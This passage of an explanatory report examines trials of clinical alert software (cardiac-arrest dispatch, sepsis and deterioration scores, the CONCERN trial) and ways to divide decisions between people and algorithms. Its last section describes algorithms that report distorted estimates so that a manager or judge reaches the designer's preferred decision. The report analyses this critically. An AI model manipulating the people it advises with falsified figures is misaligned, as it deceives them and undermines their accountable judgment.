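| Share of arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software detected more cardiac arrests but also raised many more false alarms, which made up more than four in five of its alerts.

The randomised trial covered calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest. In a random half of them, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and in the other half the software recorded the alert but hid it. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a doctor. The main results cover the 654 calls with a confirmed arrest.

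| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a confirmed arrest | 336 | 318 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 208 (61.9%) | 206 (64.8%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

Chance could easily produce a difference of 2.6 percentage points in a trial of this size. The 95% range for the difference in recognition runs from about 2 points worse with the alert to 7 points better.

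The alerts could not have improved recognition much in this trial. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests, but even without an alert they recognised 90.5% of those the software had detected. The software and the dispatchers were evidently responding to many of the same words, so the software often missed the arrests that dispatchers missed. Even if every dispatcher who saw an alert had recognised the arrest, the improvement would have been only 9.5 points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study.

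Dispatchers still missed 22 arrests with the alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues attribute this to poor compliance and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. But a dispatcher who disregarded an alert was usually right. Across both groups, 1,519 false alerts occurred in calls that received less than the full cardiac arrest response, and the software detected 54 arrests that dispatchers missed. If these were the calls on which dispatcher and software disagreed, the software was right in about 3% of them.

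That may still be a good reason to follow the alerts. Sending the full response after every alert would have meant about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised, and increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. Under the cut-off rule, this is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a needless ambulance and doctor. Many people would accept that trade-off. But a dispatcher may find it hard to act on a 3% chance when the caller has just described a patient who seems to be breathing, especially since the software gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out.

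Recognising a cardiac arrest is also only an intermediate step. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93% of the arrests but gave CPR instructions in 65%. The alert appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers typically recognised an arrest, but those who saw it did not recognise arrests any faster. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without them. This problem could also have affected the Dane County trial.

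The Copenhagen trial is now several years old, and missed cardiac arrests remain common. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from November 2025, reports that dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of arrests during the first call. The review cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls to show the potential of such software. This analysis measures what the software would have detected, and the Copenhagen trial is a reason not to assume that dispatchers would act on its alerts.

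### From an alert to a better outcome

A correct prediction helps a patient on a hospital ward only if the alert comes in time, a staff member notices it and goes to the bedside, and the visit reveals something the staff did not already know. The staff must then give an effective treatment.

In an invented example, 100 patients will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. The software alerts staff in time for 60 of them, and staff check 45 of these. They already knew about 25 of the 45, so they learn about the other 20 from the alerts. Ten of the 20 get a treatment they would not otherwise have had, and it works for five. At the same rates, a better algorithm that gave timely alerts for 72 patients would save six patients instead of five. Getting staff to check everyone the existing algorithm flags would save between six and seven. A large gain in accuracy can therefore produce a small gain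 in health, which a trial may fail to detect.

False alarms make staff less likely to check. At Stanford Hospital, researchers chose a cut-off of 65 out of 100 for the Epic Deterioration Index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that at this cut-off, one in five alerts was correct, and the index identified one in five of the patients who later needed their care escalated. To help ensure that staff responded, Stanford sent each alert to both the nurse and the physician, with instructions to meet and work through a checklist.

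Staff may face more false alarms than the usual statistics suggest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of a score sold by Epic that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Evaluations commonly give each patient a single score, the highest one before sepsis began. Over 31,951 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.86 when measured this way and 0.62 when the researchers counted every prediction separately.

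The gap arises because the software scores each patient many times during one stay. A patient who will develop sepsis may have one high score and 39 ordinary ones. An evaluation that uses only the highest score counts this patient as a success, but a nurse checking the screen at a random moment will probably see an ordinary score. About 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only about 4% of individual high predictions were correct.

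An alert can also come too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version of Epic's score in two county emergency departments during 2023. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and in 31% of these the patient had sepsis at some point. When the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, 7.6% of alerts were correct, and the score caught 14.7% of cases. The median lead time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came no earlier than the sepsis.

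### Remote nurses and direct alerts

A hospital can reduce false alarms by having someone check each alert before it reaches the ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated such a programme in 21 hospitals. When a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reached 8%, nurses working away from the ward reviewed the patient's record. If they agreed that the patient was in danger, they contacted the hospital's rapid response team.

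Suppose the software produces 100 alerts, ten of them for patients who will deteriorate. The remote nurses dismiss 60 false alarms and one real case. The ward receives the other 39 alerts, nine of them correct, so the share of correct alerts rises from 10% to 23%. Staff at the bedside have more reason to respond, but the review takes time, and the ward gets no alert for one patient who will deteriorate. The remote nurses can read notes that the algorithm doesn't use, but they can't see the patient.

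Patients in the programme were less likely to die within 30 days of an alert than patients who reached the same level of risk in hospitals where the programme had not yet started. The adjusted relative risk was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If 20 out of 100 flagged patients would have died without the programme, about 17 would die with it. The hospitals adopted the programme at different times, in an order that was not randomly assigned, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference.

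Earlier randomised trials of direct alerts found no benefit. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a 2013 trial by Bailey and colleagues in one American hospital with 19,116 patients. The alerts were good at identifying patients who would die or need intensive care, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager changed neither outcome. In 2014, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* reported on alerts sent straight to the rapid response team at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. Among 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts reached the team went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were withheld. A trial of this size could easily miss a difference of five percentage points.

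*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared patients at a British hospital before and after it began automatically sending abnormal vital signs to its rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study had no comparison group in the later period, so it can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes at the hospital.

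These results do not establish that remote nurses are better than direct alerts. The programme with remote nurses was much larger but, unlike the 2013 and 2014 trials, did not randomise patients. The 2013 trial does show that accurate alerts are not enough to improve outcomes, even when they reach a person responsible for the ward.

### Ward trials up to 2026

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the randomised evidence up to July 2026. It includes 28 trials and bases its main comparisons on the most similar ones. The table gives the odds of each outcome relative to standard care, with 95% ranges. A value below 1 means the odds were lower with the technology.

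| | Death | Transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Alerts or displays from predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

These ranges are too wide to guide a purchase. If 5% of patients die under standard care, the range for deaths with predictive models is about 3% to 11%. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in all these comparisons as very low. No trial had compared the three approaches directly.

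There is even less evidence on cardiac arrest itself. Arrests on ordinary wards are uncommon, so most scores predict a wider set of events, such as death or transfer to intensive care. Yin and colleagues could pool only three trials that reported confirmed arrests or resuscitation, and all three tested response systems based on fixed rules, not predictive models. The combined odds ratio was 0.94 (range 0.77 to 1.14).

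CoMET, one of the newest trials, also shows how clinicians' private information can disrupt an experiment. Researchers equipped some beds on acute cardiology wards, but not others, with a display of the patient's changing risk, which software calculated from continuous heart monitoring. The display did not improve outcomes, but staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with a display, and preferred to give those beds to patients who seemed sicker. The researchers stopped counting patients who moved. If the sickest patients left the ordinary beds, those who remained would look healthier than a random group, which could hide a benefit of the display. Yin and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias for this reason.

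Yin and colleagues suggest several reasons why an accurate model may not help. Staff may not trust it, it may be unclear who should respond, or staff may already know about the problem. They are particularly likely to know already if the model has learned to use the staff's own actions as signs of danger.

### Clinicians' suspicion in the data

Medical records partly reflect what clinicians think. A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood test, and the order enters the record before the result does. An algorithm can learn that patients with such an order are at risk, whatever the result.

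Suppose doctors order a certain test for 100 of 1,000 patients because they suspect sepsis. Thirty of the 100 have sepsis, compared with nine of the other 900. An algorithm that uses only whether a doctor ordered the test has an AUC of 0.85, which is higher than that of many published scores. It is useless as a warning because it raises a patient's risk score only after the doctor has begun to act. If researchers limited the algorithm to data from before the order, its AUC would fall to 0.5, the same as guessing.

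In hospital records, the frequency and timing of tests can be a strong signal of a patient's health. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic and graded them by how sick they were. Patients with a severity grade of 4 had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. Agniel and colleagues (2018) reported that whether and when a laboratory test was ordered could predict a patient's survival better than the test's result.

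Information from clinicians' behaviour makes a score more accurate but can make it less useful to them. Kamran and colleagues showed in 2024 that a sepsis score can lose accuracy when researchers count only predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis. A hospital that wants to know whether a score will help its doctors should therefore ask how accurate the score's predictions are before that point.

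The second version of Epic's score did better on this kind of test. Epic released it in November 2022, after independent evaluations found that the first version performed poorly. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains the new version on its own patients, whereas the first used the same weights everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, tested the new version at four American sites. The researchers took an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as a sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when measured against that moment.

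Among patients the score correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognized the condition, depending on the site. Some of these lead times could be long enough to start treatment earlier. But an order records when a clinician acted, and a nurse may have been worried for some time before that. Tuttle and colleagues also found that the same version's individual predictions had low accuracy, so staff would have to pick out the useful warnings from many false ones.

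### The CONCERN trial

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before vital signs change. The patient may look paler, seem slightly confused or take longer to recover after turning over. A worried nurse tends to check the patient more often and add comments to the record. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, other staff rarely read these comments. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) adds that nurses can find it hard to justify calling for help when the vital signs still look normal.

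The CONCERN early warning system is designed to treat the frequency and timing of nurses' checks and notes as signs of worry. It uses them to estimate a patient's risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours, and updates the estimate every hour. The algorithm does not observe a nurse's worry directly, and often the physician doesn't either. The score can therefore give a physician new information even if the nurse learns nothing from it.

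*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. In 37 randomly chosen units, staff saw each patient's risk as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. They could open the icon to see what had raised the risk, but no alarm interrupted their work. The other 37 units continued as before. The trial ran for a year in each of two hospital systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in April 2025.

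The table gives the counts from the 2024 preprint. Patients who had already chosen comfort care or declined resuscitation were not in the analysis.

| | Usual care | CONCERN shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 27,869 | 33,024 |
| Deaths | 265 (0.95%) | 181 (0.55%) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 377 (1.4%) | 505 (1.5%) |
| Sepsis | 1,578 (5.7%) | 1,461 (4.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower with CONCERN (95% interval, 22% to 47%). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely. These results suggest that staff recognised danger sooner and moved patients while treatment could still help. The trial found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or in readmissions within 30 days.

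NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, calculated from the death rates that CONCERN prevented one death for every 250 patients. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because 12 of the trial's 21 intensive care units were in the usual-care group, which would tend to raise that group's death rate whether or not staff saw CONCERN's scores. If the adjusted reduction of 36% is right and 0.95% of patients would have died without CONCERN, the system prevented one death for about every 300 stays, which would still be a large benefit from displaying an icon on a screen.

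The preprint's count of deaths is also a problem, because the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death, so more transfers could lower the number of recorded deaths without saving anyone. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. The extra transfers alone are too few to explain the difference in deaths, but the score may also have changed which patients went to intensive care. A count of all deaths in hospital, including those after another serious event, would be more convincing.

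The effect on length of stay was smaller than Rossetti and colleagues first reported. Their preprint gave an adjusted ratio of 0.914, a reduction of almost 9%. Yin and colleagues cite a 2026 correction to the published paper that puts the ratio at 0.96, with a 95% range from 0.93 to 0.99. At that ratio, an average stay of about a week would be roughly seven hours shorter.

The CONCERN trial produced the most encouraging randomised result so far for a predictive score on hospital wards. Yin and colleagues left it out of their main estimates because it combined ordinary wards with intensive care and reported deaths in a form they could not pool with the other trials. A second trial in other hospitals would be valuable because the score depends on local charting habits. If a hospital required nurses to chart every patient hourly, or gave them so many patients that they had no time for extra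 notes, the charting pattern that signals a nurse's worry could disappear. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that nursing practices in other countries may differ.

### Why evidence from hospitals differs from evidence from courts

Hospital trials can count their main outcome directly, because the hospital records a patient's death whether or not staff responded to an alert. The researchers in Dane County, by contrast, had to infer the change in needless cash bails. Hospitals still lack test results for patients whom doctors choose not to test, as with suspected heart attacks, but a trial that compares deaths does not depend on those results.

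Clinicians can also gather more facts before deciding on treatment. An alert usually leads to a bedside check, which does little harm if the patient is well. Suppose a needless check does one unit of harm and a missed deterioration does 50. Checking is then worthwhile when the risk of deterioration is above 1/51, or about 2%. A hospital can reasonably use that cut-off and send nurses to many patients who turn out to be fine, whereas a court that used it for jailing people would detain nearly everyone.

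The nurse's check then separates the patients further. Suppose 100 patients have alerts and ten of them will deteriorate. A nurse finds a worrying sign in eight of those ten and in nine of the other 90. The risk is now 47% for the 17 patients with the sign and about 2% for the 83 without it. The hospital can call a doctor for the 17 and check the others again in an hour. The score determines only which patients the nurse checks first, and the nurse gets private information from the visit it prompted. A judge can ask questions at a hearing and sometimes revisit bail later, but no examination can show whether a defendant will commit a crime next month.

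When a hospital risk score warns staff about a patient, treatment can prevent the predicted event and may help the patient who receives it. Jail can also prevent a new offence in the community, but only by detaining the defendant, which is the harm that makes a false positive so serious in bail. The benefit of a medical warning therefore depends on what staff can do about it. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of death won't save a patient if no treatment can prevent it, though it may give the patient and family time to decide about care.

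Successful treatment also makes an alert hard to judge afterwards, just as it distorts the data used to retrain a score. If a nurse responds to an alert by giving fluids and the patient stays well, the alert may have saved the patient or been a false alarm. To tell the difference, a hospital needs a comparison group of similar patients whose alerts stay hidden. Staff may be reluctant to hide warnings they believe in, as in CoMET, where clinicians moved their sickest patients to the beds with a display.

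## Ways to divide the decision between person and algorithm

In most of the courts and hospitals described so far, the algorithm scores every case and a person makes every decision and can ignore the score. This arrangement often fails to outperform the person or the algorithm alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with the algorithm's help did best in only 16 of the articles. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination does worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

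A court or hospital can divide the work in other ways, and each of them rests on a different assumption about private information.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Assumption about private information | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | The person, in every case | The person can tell when it outweighs the score | The person acts on noise |
| Override with written reasons or approval | The person, subject to a check | The person can put it into words | Good overrides disappear along with bad ones |
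| Person's assessment as an input | The algorithm, in every case | The person has it but may weigh it badly | A rare, decisive fact gets only average weight |
| Deferral | The algorithm in some cases, the person in the rest | Recorded inputs show where it is useful | Nobody looks for it in the automated cases |
| Selective advice | The person, in every case | The person uses it well in some kinds of case | The designer misjudges how people respond |

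### Reasons and approval

A person who is free to override the score has the difficult task of noticing the relevant fact, judging how much of it the score already reflects, and ignoring everything else. Only about a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on their algorithm by overriding it. Some organisations therefore make overriding harder. Kentucky judges had to give a reason, and some overrides at the child-abuse hotline needed a supervisor's approval.

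Requiring extra work to override a recommendation discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. Suppose an official would override 100 recommendations, improving 40 decisions and making 60 worse. If paperwork deters half of each kind, the net harm falls from 20 decisions to 10. If the official would instead improve 60 decisions and make 40 worse, the same paperwork cuts the net benefit from 20 to 10. A supervisor who reviews overrides can do better than paperwork only by telling good ones from bad. If the supervisor approves 80% of the second official's good overrides and 40% of the bad ones, 48 decisions improve and 16 get worse, so the net benefit rises to 32.

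Whether a supervisor can check an override depends on the kind of private information behind it. A supervisor who reads the same file can notice that an official misread a conviction, but can't check how a patient looked an hour ago. Having to explain a decision may also change it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) cites psychological research in which people who had to spell out their criteria moved towards ones that were easier to communicate but less reliable. A nurse who must justify an override might wait for a borderline blood pressure reading instead of acting on the change in the patient's manner that worried her. But written reasons leave a record, and a hospital that reads them may find a fact that comes up often enough to add to the algorithm's inputs.

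### The person's assessment as an input

An organisation can reverse the usual order, so that the person first gives an assessment, *H*, and the algorithm then combines it with the recorded inputs, *X*, to produce a score, *f*(*X*, *H*). This suits people who have useful information but give it too much weight, like the emergency doctor in the earlier example. The algorithm can learn from thousands of past cases how much weight to give their assessments.

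The algorithm learns the average risk associated with each human rating. Suppose a nurse's rating of "very worried" usually goes with a 15% risk of deterioration, and she now gives that rating because the patient has just had a seizure. The score is still 15%, because the algorithm can't distinguish this rating from any other "very worried." A hospital that wants her to act on the seizure has to let her override the combined score, and must then decide how freely she may do so.

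People who learn how their ratings affect the result may also choose ratings to get the outcome they want. The weight the algorithm learned from earlier, more honest ratings will then be wrong. In bail cases, if judges detain everyone they rate as dangerous, the court never learns how often those ratings are right, so it has no data for setting the weight.

### When to pass a case to a person

Under deferral, the algorithm decides some cases and passes the others to a person. For a case with recorded inputs *x*, let *L*ₐ(*x*) be the algorithm's expected loss, *L*ₚ(*x*) the person's expected loss, and *t* the cost of the person's time. The algorithm should pass the case on when

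*L*ₚ(*x*) + *t* < *L*ₐ(*x*).

If every error does the same harm, the losses are just error rates. In this example, the recorded inputs divide cases into two kinds.

| | Share of cases | Algorithm's error rate | Person's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 60% | 5% | 12% |
| Harder cases | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| **All cases** | 100% | 15% | 16% |

If the algorithm decides the easier cases and the person decides the harder ones, the error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 22% = 11.8%, lower than either achieves alone. If one of them had to decide every case, the algorithm would be the better choice because it is slightly better overall.

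The cost of a person's time can outweigh the benefit of passing harder cases to them. A person's error rate on those cases is 8 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, so if an error costs $1,000, human review saves an average of $80 in errors per case. Passing the cases on is worthwhile if a review costs $50 but not if it costs $100.

Passing the cases with the most uncertain predictions to a person requires no data about human decision makers. It works in this example only because the person is better than the algorithm at those cases. If the person's error rate on them were 35%, passing them on would raise the total error rate to 17%. In New York, Rambachan's results favoured letting the algorithm decide for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk and leaving those in between to judges.

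The person's error rate is difficult to obtain. Suppose 100 defendants have the same recorded inputs, and the algorithm would release all of them. A judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court, and detains the other 20. Let *k* be the unknown number of those 20 who would have missed court. The judge makes 12 + (20 − *k*) errors, and the algorithm would make 12 + *k*. If *k* is 15, the judge makes 17 errors and the algorithm 27, so the court should leave these cases to the judge. If *k* is 5, the judge makes 27 and the algorithm 17. The 12 missed hearings in the court's records count equally against both, so the court cannot tell from those records which is better, though comparisons with more lenient judges can narrow the range for *k*.

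A person's error rate may also change once the algorithm defers only the harder cases to them. They have more time for each case but may lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. In the table, the split is better than full automation as long as the person's error rate on harder cases is below 30%, before counting the person's time.

Even a well-estimated rule sorts cases only by recorded inputs, so it can miss relevant facts. For example, it would still classify a defendant with a spotless record and a low score as an easier case if the defendant had told a cellmate about plans to leave the country. A judge with free override might learn of those plans at the hearing, but under deferral there may be no hearing.

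### Advice only where it should help

With selective advice, the person makes every decision and the algorithm gives a recommendation only in some cases, which avoids this blind spot. McLaughlin and Spiess worked out which cases those should be.

They assume that advice moves people only towards what it recommends, so a recommendation to release has no effect on a defendant whom the judge would have released anyway. It changes the decision only if the judge would otherwise have detained the defendant and follows the advice. Its value therefore depends on how those defendants would behave if released, not on the average risk of everyone with the same score.

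Among the 100 defendants above, a recommendation to release can affect only the 20 the judge would detain. Suppose 15 of those 20 would miss court, which makes the overall risk among the 100 defendants 27%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an algorithm deciding alone should still release everyone. But if the judge always followed its recommendation to release, errors would rise from 17 to 27, so the algorithm should make no recommendation to the judge.

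The general rule is to recommend an action only where reversing the person's unaided decisions would help on average. People don't follow advice at random, however, and McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this with a number, κ. It is the least number of times as likely people are to follow advice when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. If both errors are equally harmful, the algorithm should recommend reversing a type of decision when the share of mistakes among such decisions is at least

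1 / (1 + κ).

When κ is 1, people are no better than chance at choosing which advice to follow, and the algorithm should give advice only if at least half of their decisions are mistakes. When κ is 3, a quarter is enough. In the example, exactly a quarter of the detentions (5 of 20) are mistakes. A judge who follows the advice in 60% of the mistaken detentions and 20% of the correct ones will fix three errors and create three. A judge who is better at telling good advice from bad would benefit from it, even though most of the detentions were right. If κ is below 1, people are more likely to accept bad advice than good, and the algorithm should give advice less often.

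McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this rule gives the largest guaranteed improvement under their assumptions. They assume, among other things, that people follow at least some good advice and that introducing the tool doesn't worsen the decisions people make when they don't follow its advice. When κ is 1, the rule chooses the same cases as deferral with no penalty for using the person's time.

A court sees outcomes only for the people its judges released, so it could learn from its own records when to recommend more detention, but not when to recommend more release.

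Withholding a recommendation also avoids the pressure to follow it, which is why *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) proposed doing so. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people relied more on the advice they received when an algorithm withheld some of it. A person can filter the advice instead, as the remote nurses did when they screened alerts before they reached the ward.

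### An experiment with selective compliance

McLaughlin and Spiess tested their approach in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants saw which job an applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, which was the algorithm's only input. A chart showed everyone how job and type together determined whether an applicant was good. All applicants for engineering were good, compared with 60% for sales and 40% for communications. Someone who made the best use of either job or type alone would be right 76% of the time.

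One of the five personality types, E, shows how advice can differ from prediction. At least half of all type-E applicants were good, so an algorithm acting alone should hire them. But this was true only because of the engineers, whom participants could recognise as good without help. Most type-E applicants for the other two jobs were bad, so an algorithm designed for participants who ignore advice about engineers should recommend rejecting type E.

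| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Departures from advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best for an algorithm acting alone | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, but withheld for two types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, but withheld for two types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

With the ordinary recommendations, participants did about as well as the algorithm would have done alone. With any of the other three, they did significantly better than either the algorithm or unaided people, and they also departed from the advice more often. A company that judged its algorithm by how often managers followed it would therefore have picked the ordinary recommendations, which were the worst of the four.

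The most successful algorithm gave advice in every case. Withholding some advice improved the ordinary recommendations but not the ones designed for sales and communications, where the small difference could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for anticipating which advice people will ignore than for withholding advice. Participants used their own information imperfectly when they had no advice. With the last set of recommendations in the table, a perfectly rational person would have made one mistake in 25, but real participants made about five.

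Combining the recommendations that work best for each type of case may not produce the best algorithm, which is a problem for anyone who wants to design such advice from data. McLaughlin and Spiess looked up which recommendation had produced the most accurate decisions for each personality type in any version of the experiment, and combined these into the algorithm in the third row. It was 2.8 points less accurate than the one in the fourth row. That should not happen if people respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever the algorithm recommends in other cases. Participants apparently responded to the algorithm as a whole, so a hospital that changed its advice for one kind of patient might find that staff responded differently to its advice for other patients.

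The game was also unusually favourable to clever advice, because its designers knew exactly what participants knew and participants could read how their algorithm worked. Even so, about 35% of those who began the survey failed a question about the rules of the game and could not continue. Of the 961 who then received an algorithm, 376 got a question about it wrong, and in that group most differences between algorithms were too noisy to distinguish from chance. A manager who misunderstood the best algorithm and trusted it completely would reject type-E engineers, all of whom were good.

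### Reminders of what the algorithm cannot see

Participants in the hiring game saw an on-screen reminder that they knew the applicant's job and that the algorithm didn't have this information. People who use real tools are often unsure what information the algorithm has. Holstein and colleagues describe interviews with child-abuse hotline workers who didn't know this and wanted the software to make it clearer.

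An experiment tested reminders about the facts a model lacks on 664 people in the United States, who predicted the sale prices of houses with the model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model used only five. It lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each prediction, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. One group received no reminder, another read a notice at the start listing the three missing facts, and a third saw the notice at the start and again beside every house, with the facts highlighted.

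Participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online tended to disregard the model, but when a reminder appeared beside every house, they relied much more on a combination of the model's prediction and the three missing facts.

Neither kind of reminder made a significant difference to accuracy overall. All three groups beat the model, by an average of about $17,500 per house without reminders, $15,600 with the single notice and $20,200 with repeated ones. Among less experienced participants, the single notice slightly increased errors. That effect was barely distinguishable from chance, but a warning about what a model lacks could plausibly cause it by making people distrust the model without teaching them how to correct it.

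Under these conditions, participants had little need for the reminders. They had eight facts on the screen and saw the true price after each practice house, so they could discover for themselves that the model undervalued good materials. Afterwards, 80% said they had used at least one of the missing facts. A hotline worker may have hundreds of facts to look through and may wait months for an outcome. Reminders might help more there, but they might also do more harm.

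The harm could come from double counting. Heating predicted price well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other facts already carried most of the same information. Reminding people that the model lacks this fact may lead them to adjust for something the model has mostly accounted for. Participants in this experiment didn't do so, perhaps because most of the houses had the same heating. In a courtroom, nobody can check for the same overlap if the missing fact isn't in any database.

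### What an intervention would change

All the arrangements above can fail if the algorithm estimates the wrong quantity. A risk score leaves out what would happen if the judge intervened, so the triage score of Imai and colleagues is based on the outcomes both with and without cash bail. It divides defendants into four groups according to whether they would be arrested under each decision. The table uses their names for the groups to sort two invented sets of 100 defendants.

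| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: not arrested under either decision | 65 | 60 |
| Preventable: arrested only if released without bail | 25 | 5 |
| Backlash: arrested only if the judge requires bail | 5 | 10 |
| Hopeless: arrested under either decision | 5 | 25 |
| **Arrests if the judge releases all of them** | 30 | 30 |
| **Arrests if the judge requires bail from all of them** | 10 | 35 |

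A risk score gives everyone in the table the same 30%, so a cut-off based on risk alone would treat sets A and B identically. But on balance, requiring bail would prevent 20 arrests in set A and add five in set B, perhaps because some people lose their jobs while they are in jail. If bail does 15% as much harm as an arrest, a judge should require it when it reduces the chance of arrest by more than 15 percentage points, which justifies bail for set A but not for set B.

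Each defendant receives only one decision, so nobody can find out which group an individual belongs to. The sizes of the groups are also uncertain, because Set A's totals of 30 and 10 would be the same with 20 preventable defendants, ten hopeless ones and no backlash. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an evaluator to value each decision as a sum, with one part for the outcome that follows it and another for the outcome each alternative would have produced. That value can still include the regret over needless bail described earlier, and its average depends only on the arrest rates under each decision.

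Estimating those rates depends on the earlier assumption that the researchers saw everything the judges saw. That assumption is reasonable for Utah's written files but would not be for Dane County's live hearings, so the method is most reliable in courts where the judge has least to add to the algorithm. A hospital could sometimes avoid the assumption by assigning treatments at random, but a court can hardly assign jail that way.

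The choice of values also affects which rule is best. Imai and colleagues used the Utah data to find simple rules that would have given the best results under many different values. Under some values, the best rule for missed court dates required bail from far fewer people once it also counted hearings missed after bail. Their paper provides a framework for evaluating decisions, not a score that judges could use.

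### When advice becomes control

When an algorithm is designed around people's responses, its designer chooses whatever message will produce the preferred decision, rather than just having the algorithm report an estimate. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, ask how far a designer could steer people's decisions this way.

In one of Xu and Dean's examples, a loan manager is too cautious about applicants who will probably repay. When the algorithm reports an 80% chance of repayment, the manager acts as if it were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this habit can report 94% instead, so that the manager acts as if the chance were 80%. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women. To obtain the same decision for a man and a woman who deserve equal treatment, the algorithm gives the man a favourable rating of 0.64 and the woman one of 0.27. Xu and Dean show that,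 under fairly general conditions, an algorithm could learn such habits from a person's past responses to honest recommendations.

This approach is attractive if the person is biased. Xu and Dean describe it as a "soft" way to carry out the algorithm's decision, close to replacing the person. The objection is that the designer has chosen the result, but the manager still signs the decision and answers for it. The same technique would work for a lender that wanted to overcome a manager's justified caution.

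Their model assumes that the person has no private information, and steering does most damage when that assumption is false. Suppose the manager learns that an applicant's main customer has gone bankrupt, which the algorithm doesn't know and which divides the odds of repayment by four. If the manager starts from the undistorted estimate of 80%, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, a 50% chance of repayment. If the manager starts from the inflated 94%, the result is about 80%, which is far too high even though the manager has adjusted correctly for the bankruptcy.

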